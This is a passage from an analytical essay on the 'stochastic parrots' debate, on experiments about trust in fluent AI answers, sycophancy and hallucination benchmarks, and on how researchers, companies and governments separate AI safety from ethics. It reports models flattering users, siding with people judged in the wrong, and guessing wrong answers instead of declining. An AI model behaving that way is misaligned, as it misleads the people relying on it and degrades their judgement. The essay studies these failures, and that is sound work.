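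The example suits text-only training, but it removes what developers have since added. It also relies on readers judging by what they could do themselves. Gyges similarly objects that the octopus would learn very little from a few thousand telegrams but might do much better if it lived for a million years and heard every telephone call ever made. Bender and Koller would answer that the amount of text is irrelevant. That follows from their definition, but it doesn't show what a system with that much text will be able to do.

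In the same lecture, Bender explained the phrase "stochastic parrot" by repeating the 2021 definition and adding that when a model's output seems to make sense, "it's because we are making sense of it". She tied this to accountability, as did a footnote in the 2021 paper. To tell whether a system has communicative intent or merely steers its output towards a topic, the footnote suggested asking whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

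On that reading, no mathematical proof could show that a model means anything. Bender and Koller considered a similar case in 2020, in which a system trained only on separate texts in two languages learns to translate as well as the best systems. They wrote that this result would seem to contradict their conclusion, or else might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who accepts the second explanation can also say that writing proofs, or anything else a model learns to do, doesn't require understanding.

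This part of the dispute is about the word "meaning". Gyges calls the definition circular because it places meaning outside language, and the argument then relies on text being made of language. On other theories, meaning lies at least partly in how words occur together, or in the role a sentence plays in reasoning and action, and current models do much better by those standards. Two people could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it understands, and no experiment would settle that disagreement.

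The practical advice that Bender and colleagues drew from the theory is easier to judge. They suspected that the effort going into large language models was leading researchers "down the garden path", away from systems that understand language. They were wrong about which research would succeed, since the systems that proved theorems in 2026 were developed from those models. Bender and Koller had been more careful, allowing that large language models might become important components of an eventual solution.

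Gyges thinks the theory has also harmed AI ethics. Many of the most serious harms happen because the models work. They write essays good enough for students to hand in as their own, and Gyges says the Chinese government uses models in minority languages for surveillance. Anyone convinced that such systems are useless will be slow to notice these dangers. The objection is fair to people who use "stochastic parrot" as a general dismissal, but less fair to the 2021 paper, which discussed automatic essay writing and extremist propaganda, both of which depend on models writing convincingly.

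### How well people judge fluent answers

The second claim is about people, and researchers can test it directly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to read a model's answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Some saw answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and others saw GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions. The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers, so they had to judge them by how the explanations read.

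The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. They took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counted how often the right one was rated higher, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. It happened in 75 to 78 percent of pairs using the models' probabilities, but in only 59 or 60 percent using the participants' estimates. So the models had useful information about which answers to trust, and most of it never reached the reader.

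In the multiple-choice experiments, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The design may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent right, and participants may have expected the performance they knew from ordinary use. That would explain why their estimates were too high overall, but not why participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

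A second experiment comes closer to testing fluency itself. The researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". A long explanation from GPT-3.5 was about 115 words and a short one 34, and the briefest version gave only the answer and the expression of confidence. People trusted the longer explanations more, but the extra words didn't help them recognise wrong answers. This is good evidence for what Bender and colleagues had argued mostly from linguistics and examples.

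The same experiment suggested a remedy. Because readers took expressions of doubt seriously, Steyvers and colleagues used responses from their existing data to simulate a model whose answers expressed doubt whenever its internal probability was low. In the simulation, people's confidence matched the models' accuracy much better. The researchers did not test this on new participants, and it did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Still, this technical fix came directly from measuring the problem, and it doesn't depend on any theory of whether models understand.

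Bender's remedy in the 2023 lecture was a rule about when to use machine text. Among other conditions, either the content should be unimportant or somebody should be able to check it thoroughly and efficiently. For each of several possible uses in a hospital, she asked whether staff could verify the output, correct its biases and find the time to do so. Machine translation failed all three tests. Summaries of a patient's visit failed on time, because a doctor who checks every line saves little time by not writing it. Bender concluded that synthetic text is almost never useful in high-stakes settings. That conclusion now seems too sweeping, but the rule fits current models better than the theory does. Under the rule, a mathematician could presumably use a model whose proofs Lean can check, while a patient who has no way to check a diagnosis should still be wary of it.

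### Flattery and trust

More recent experiments concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users, which AI developers now treat as a safety problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models approved of what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

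The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model in a live chat.

| Experiment | Increase in feeling "in the right" after a flattering reply | Decrease in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
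| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 43% | 21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% | 10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, and Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do rather than whether they later apologised. But participants also trusted the flattering models more and were keener to use them again, so a company that trains its models on users' preferences may make the problem worse. This complicates the first objection to Bender and Koller, because even if feedback from people may connect a model's words to the world, as Gyges argues, it can also teach the model to say what people like to hear.

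Sycophancy differs somewhat from the harm that "Stochastic Parrots" focused on in 2021, which was text that people mistake for the words of someone accountable. Writing in a warm, human-like style did not significantly change the effect on people's judgement, so the flattering content mattered more than the style. In the second experiment, people who knew that the advice came from an AI system were influenced about as much as people who thought it came from a person. This weakens the case for watermarking, because knowing that a machine wrote something may not make readers more cautious.

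### How often models guess

Fluent text misleads people less if it is usually true, or if the model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures both with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When the firm introduced the test in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

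The firm's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures what a model does when it fails to give the right answer, and excludes lucky guesses because they are correct.

Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 10. Its rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50 percent. Another model answers 30 correctly, gets 14 wrong and declines 56, for a rate of 14 out of 70, or 20 percent. The second model has the lower rate because it more often declines when it doesn't have the correct answer, but it still gives four more wrong answers than the first.

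These are some rates from autumn 2026, as Artificial Analysis reported them in October and November and on the test's current page:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B, a very small model | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

The most knowledgeable model on the test, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, which implies that the model answered only about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. But when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one slightly more than half the time instead of refusing.

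The differences between companies suggest that guessing depends at least partly on how developers train their models. The rate of guessing can also fall quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92 percent. Its successor had a rate of 59 percent in November, but the firm had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy, so the higher figure doesn't show that the problem got worse again. Like the audit of face-analysis software, the test gives customers a number for comparing companies, although the improvement alone doesn't prove that the test caused it.

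The rate doesn't measure how a model words its wrong answers or whether users believe them. A false answer that starts with "I am not sure" counts the same as a confident one, though Steyvers and colleagues found that readers treat the two very differently. Their study used models that are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to catch, because people have less reason to check a source that is nearly always right.

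### The withdrawal of Galactica

Critics of misleading fluency got a quick response in at least one case. In November 2022, Meta released an online demo of Galactica, a language model that was trained on scientific papers and could write summaries and encyclopedia-style articles. Users soon found that it would also write nonsense in the same scholarly style. One had it produce a "scientific paper" on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Researchers complained that such text was dangerous because it looked authoritative.

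Meta took the Galactica demo down on November 17, two days after launching it. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it" and added, "Happy?" His irritation is fairly good evidence that Meta acted because of the criticism. The critics had not proposed a way to make Galactica accurate, but Meta did not need one to switch it off. As the system's owner, it could act at once, as a software company can when someone reports a security flaw.

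Meta lost little by withdrawing the demo, however, since it was free and had hardly any regular users. It left the model available to researchers. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had similar faults and, when prompted, explained how crushed porcelain in breast milk could support a baby's digestion. OpenAI kept it online and asked users to help find its failures.

Other organisations then had to decide how to handle fluent but unreliable text. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because so many were convincing but wrong. Although the site could not retrain the model, it could refuse text that nobody had checked.

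## How researchers, companies and governments draw the line

People who sort research papers, write company policies or run government institutes decide what counts as AI safety mostly by subject and sometimes by method. Hardly any of them ask whether the work offers a remedy.

### How three studies sorted papers

Three recent studies compared AI safety with AI ethics by analysing large collections of papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the risks and remedies that the two communities study. Silva examined how far safety research addresses harm to people, particularly Black communities. Each study used a different rule to label papers as safety or ethics.

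| Study | Papers | What made a paper "safety" | What made a paper "ethics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442, from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | It matched only terms from a safety list, such as "reward hacking" | It matched only terms from an ethics list, such as "algorithmic bias" |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,550, up to July 2025 | It came from an earlier survey of safety research, or from selected laboratories and researchers | It appeared at one of two ethics conferences |
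| Silva | 69,290, from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | A language model judged that it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | A language model judged that it was mainly about harm to people and groups |

"Stochastic Parrots" counts as an ethics paper under Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's rule because they classified every paper from the conference where it appeared as ethics. Their list of safety laboratories includes Google Research, so the same text would have been a candidate for the safety collection if Bender and colleagues had published it only through Google. It might still have been excluded, because they also removed papers that did not focus on safety.

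Whether a paper proposes a remedy has little effect on whether Roytburg and Miller's lists class it as safety or ethics. The ethics list includes "debiasing" and "bias mitigation", which repair a model, while the safety list includes "red teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and "dangerous capabilities evaluation", which only test one.

They also used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and their instructions to it give a different impression. The example of a safety paper is a new method for making models produce less harmful content, and the example of an ethics paper is an analysis of gender bias in hiring algorithms. Many people probably picture the two fields this way, with safety researchers building fixes and ethics researchers finding faults. The examples may have affected which papers stayed in the study, but each paper was labelled as safety or ethics using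 the lists of terms.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated much diagnosis as a kind of remedy. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned up to three categories from a list of risks and a list of "mitigation strategies". The mitigation list includes "understanding sources of bias" (453 papers) and "energy use and carbon footprint" (14 papers), as well as safety categories such as "science of evaluations" and "forecasting and timelines". By this standard, nearly everything in "Stochastic Parrots" is a remedy. The scheme therefore can't be used to count papers without a remedy, and because only one person assigned the categories, nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed.

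Silva came closer to counting papers with and without a remedy. The language model recorded whether each paper changed a model's training, attacked the model, audited it or did something else. For papers about race, it also recorded whether the contribution was a measurement, a mitigation or a critique. The study reports no total for papers with or without a remedy, but it does break safety research down by topic. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, makes up 35 percent of safety papers, and red-teaming makes up 19 percent. Both topics are largely about finding out how models work or fail. Some of these papers must also propose fixes, given how common mitigation was in the review that Tech Policy Press described.

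Environmental harm is a minor topic even in ethics research. Silva's category for environmental and societal impact contains 33 of 4,226 ethics papers. Exclusion by safety researchers therefore can't be the only reason the energy use of language models has received little study.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller linked two researchers if they had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83 percent of the links joined people in the same field, significantly more than when they shuffled the field labels at random. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent share for ethics researchers was 68.2 percent.

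These three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation leaves out "mixed" authors, whose papers had matched terms from both lists. For every 100 links between two safety researchers, there would be about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between the fields, so 177 of 213 links, or 83 percent, would be within a field. But mixed authors made up 51 percent of the 4,564 people in the network. The study is therefore good evidence that specialists mostly work with other specialists in their own field, but it doesn't show that four-fifths of all collaboration stays within one field.

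The abstract makes a more dramatic claim, that 5 percent of papers supply over 85 percent of the connections between the two communities, but the results behind it are about authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors account for 88 percent of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the figure was still 86 percent. A few prolific people hold this network together, as they do most co-author networks.

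Ethics researchers aren't especially close to one another either. Chains of up to five links connected 15 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, and 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers. Part of the apparent distance between the fields may therefore come from how closely safety researchers work together.

Researchers can also cooperate without writing papers together. Google's researchers built on Strubell and colleagues' carbon estimate by correcting it, but a map of co-authors would not show this because the two papers had no author in common.

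Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found more overlap in the papers' topics. Safety and ethics researchers both study explanations of how models reach their answers, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The wording of their abstracts has also grown more alike over time, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers. This may be a real convergence, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI writing tools could be making all scientific prose more similar. Unlike ethics researchers, safety researchers hardly ever involve the people a system affects, and they have done little to understand or reduce bias.

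### How a definition shapes the results

Silva found that safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 percent of those accepted) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). In 2025 it overtook ethics research, which had 1,213 papers. Only 11 percent of the safety abstracts mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics abstracts.

The study uses a narrow definition of safety, centred on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Research on social bias in language models is normally classed as ethics. Silva chose the narrow definition because it resembles the one that governs companies' safety policies, and acknowledges that this choice makes the finding that race research counts as ethics "partly true by construction".

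The same caution applies to the contrast between 11 and 78 percent. The study defines ethics as research on harm to people and groups, so ethics abstracts were almost certain to mention such harm often. It did not count catastrophic risk or general references to "harmful content" as mentions of harm to people. A paper about stopping a model from helping to start a pandemic could therefore be counted as not mentioning harm to people.

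The two studies labelled many of the same papers differently because they defined safety research differently. Silva matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research, and the first stage of Silva's own sorting put only 27 percent of them in that category. Most of the others went under reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller had included work on making any model robust or explainable. The two studies agreed far more about ethics, where their labels matched for 81 percent of 2,091 papers, so researchers apparently find AI ethics easier to recognise than AI safety.

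Silva also took measurements that don't depend on these labels. Of 254 papers that dealt substantially with race, only three used the vocabulary of safety to describe the racial harm. Some of the others showed that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models better behaved, can disadvantage speakers of African American English. Most definitions of safety would cover these harmful side effects of safety measures. The researchers still presented them as ethics, so people who study bias are helping to maintain the boundary too.

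Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 percent, covered biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming by models or methods of controlling them, which makes catastrophe almost as rare a topic as race. The true share is probably higher, because the study covers only the main programmes of ten conferences, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts. But counting only work directly about catastrophe would exclude nearly everything that these conferences accepted as safety research.

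### Company safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that list which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. According to Silva, the frameworks concentrate on cyberattacks, loss of human control and weapons capable of mass casualties. Most set no threshold for discrimination, so they would not require a company to act if tests showed that its model treated Black people worse in decisions about housing or jobs.

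Silva names two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use of its models, including discriminatory results. These examples show that a company can write a rule covering discrimination. Such a rule could also set a numerical threshold, like the 80 percent rule that American regulators apply to hiring.

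The frameworks are designed to act on diagnoses that come without a fix, but they exclude research on some subjects. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Törnberg found dialect prejudice in every model tested, a much more definite result, but most frameworks attach no consequence to results of that kind.

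Companies that leave bias out of their frameworks may still address it. They have trained models against open racism for years, and they can test for bias under other policies. But California now requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework and follow it, according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026). This law can't enforce a company's promises about harms that its framework leaves out.

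Singhal also objects to what the frameworks treat as the source of danger. An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is intolerable by society's values, and engineers regard it as a property of a whole system, including the people who use it. Security can mean, more narrowly, keeping a system within limits its owner has set. In the frameworks, the developer sets the limits and mostly checks whether the model stays within them. Singhal concludes that, by these definitions, the frameworks provide security more than safety.

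Wage theft is one of the harms that Bender and Hanna want investigated. An employer could use a language model to underpay its staff without the model crossing any of the developer's limits. Research on such an employer would fall outside the frameworks partly because it would study an organisation and not a model. Singhal accepts that limits on a model can reduce real risks. But a developer can't supervise every employer, which is a reason for somebody else to study what employers do, and the results would be no less relevant to safety.

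### International agendas and reports

In May 2026, researchers, company staff and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting agenda. Diagnosing harms is one of its four parts, under the heading of risk assessment, which means research into how likely and how severe a harm is. The other three parts cover building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures and misuse.

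Some of the research the agenda cites contains no remedy. Researchers who analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, for example, found that talk of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before major news outlets covered the problem. The agenda includes more everyday harms than most company frameworks, among them sycophancy, sexual deepfakes and damage to users' mental health.

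The agenda does exclude work by method, since it covers technical research but not policy research. That would leave out the question in "Stochastic Parrots" about whether governments could regulate the use of large models. The agenda also concentrates on general-purpose systems. This focus would exclude Gender Shades, even though it was a technical audit that companies acted on, because the programs it tested each did only one job.

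Leaving out policy research is awkward because the participants themselves say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they call for stronger incentives for companies to use them. On sexual images of children, for example, they consider the science fairly mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. Research into why companies don't use the fixes they already have might help more with that than another technical fix would. The agenda partly covers this by including studies of how companies manage risk internally.

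The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of evidence that governments requested at a 2023 summit. Its first full edition (Bengio, 2025), produced by 96 experts, has sections on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. The environment section runs to about eleven pages and the bias section to eight, compared with ten for loss of control. Roytburg and Miller later cited this edition as an example of largely neglecting bias and fairness, which seems unfair given its section on bias.

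Their complaint fits the next edition better. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues restricted the report to "emerging risks", which arise from the most advanced abilities of AI systems. They explain in a footnote that this excludes the four subjects just mentioned. Two of the three criticisms in "Stochastic Parrots" were within the report's scope in January 2025 but outside it 13 months later, although nothing had happened to make bias less harmful or its remedies harder to find. The third is still covered, in sections on unreliable systems and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

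Bengio and colleagues say they made the change because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and because they want to complement other assessments, including one by a new United Nations panel. Their report still covers the effects of AI on jobs, so it is not limited to catastrophes, and they do not deny that bias is a safety problem. They are dividing the work with the other assessments, which is sensible if those reach the same officials and receive as much attention.

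The change of scope may also have affected who advises governments. The first edition's writing group included Emma Strubell, who had estimated the emissions from training language models, and Deborah Raji, who had retested the face-analysis programs. Neither is in the second edition's writing group. Many other names changed too, so there may be no connection, but there is less reason to include specialists in the environment or bias when the report has no sections on those subjects. Alondra Nelson, who had called for a broader approach to AI safety in 2023, was a senior adviser to both editions.

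### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Singhal describes the change as a new focus on national security and crime. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work would not change, so it may have given up very little research. The institute still helps to run the International AI Safety Report.

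That June, the US Commerce Department similarly turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A month later, the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on managing AI risks. Those subjects closely match the three criticisms in "Stochastic Parrots".

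Both governments were choosing which harms a public body should work on, and the American choice was openly political. Neither complained that research on these subjects lacked remedies. Both also dropped the word "safety", which supports Krueger's view that opponents had associated it with "wokeness". Researchers who had adopted the label in the hope of official support would have found it less useful in Washington by the summer of 2025.

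### Whether the label affects researchers' prospects

There is little direct evidence about the role of funding. Silva argues that company frameworks determine which tests people build and so influence which research gets funded and published, but the study has no data on grants. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think funding may be one of the main causes of hostility between the safety and ethics communities, but they leave the question to others. A useful study would compare funding applications for similar projects, some described as safety research and others as ethics research.

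The evidence about access to government is somewhat better. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that the American institute had sent new terms to its outside researchers. The institute had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked instead for work on reducing "ideological bias". The change shows that officials used labels to tell researchers what kind of help they wanted, but not how many researchers lost a role because of it.

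Conferences do not appear to shut out ethics research. In 2025 the seven general conferences in Silva's study accepted 836 papers on ethics and 1,255 on safety. Over six years, the four machine learning conferences published only 30 of the study's 254 papers about race, while the three ethics conferences published 139. The study covers only accepted papers, so it can't show whether reviewers at the machine learning conferences rejected research on race or researchers preferred to send it where they expected a better-informed audience. Giving reviewers the same paper under two titles, one about safety and the other about fairness, could show whether the label affects their decisions.
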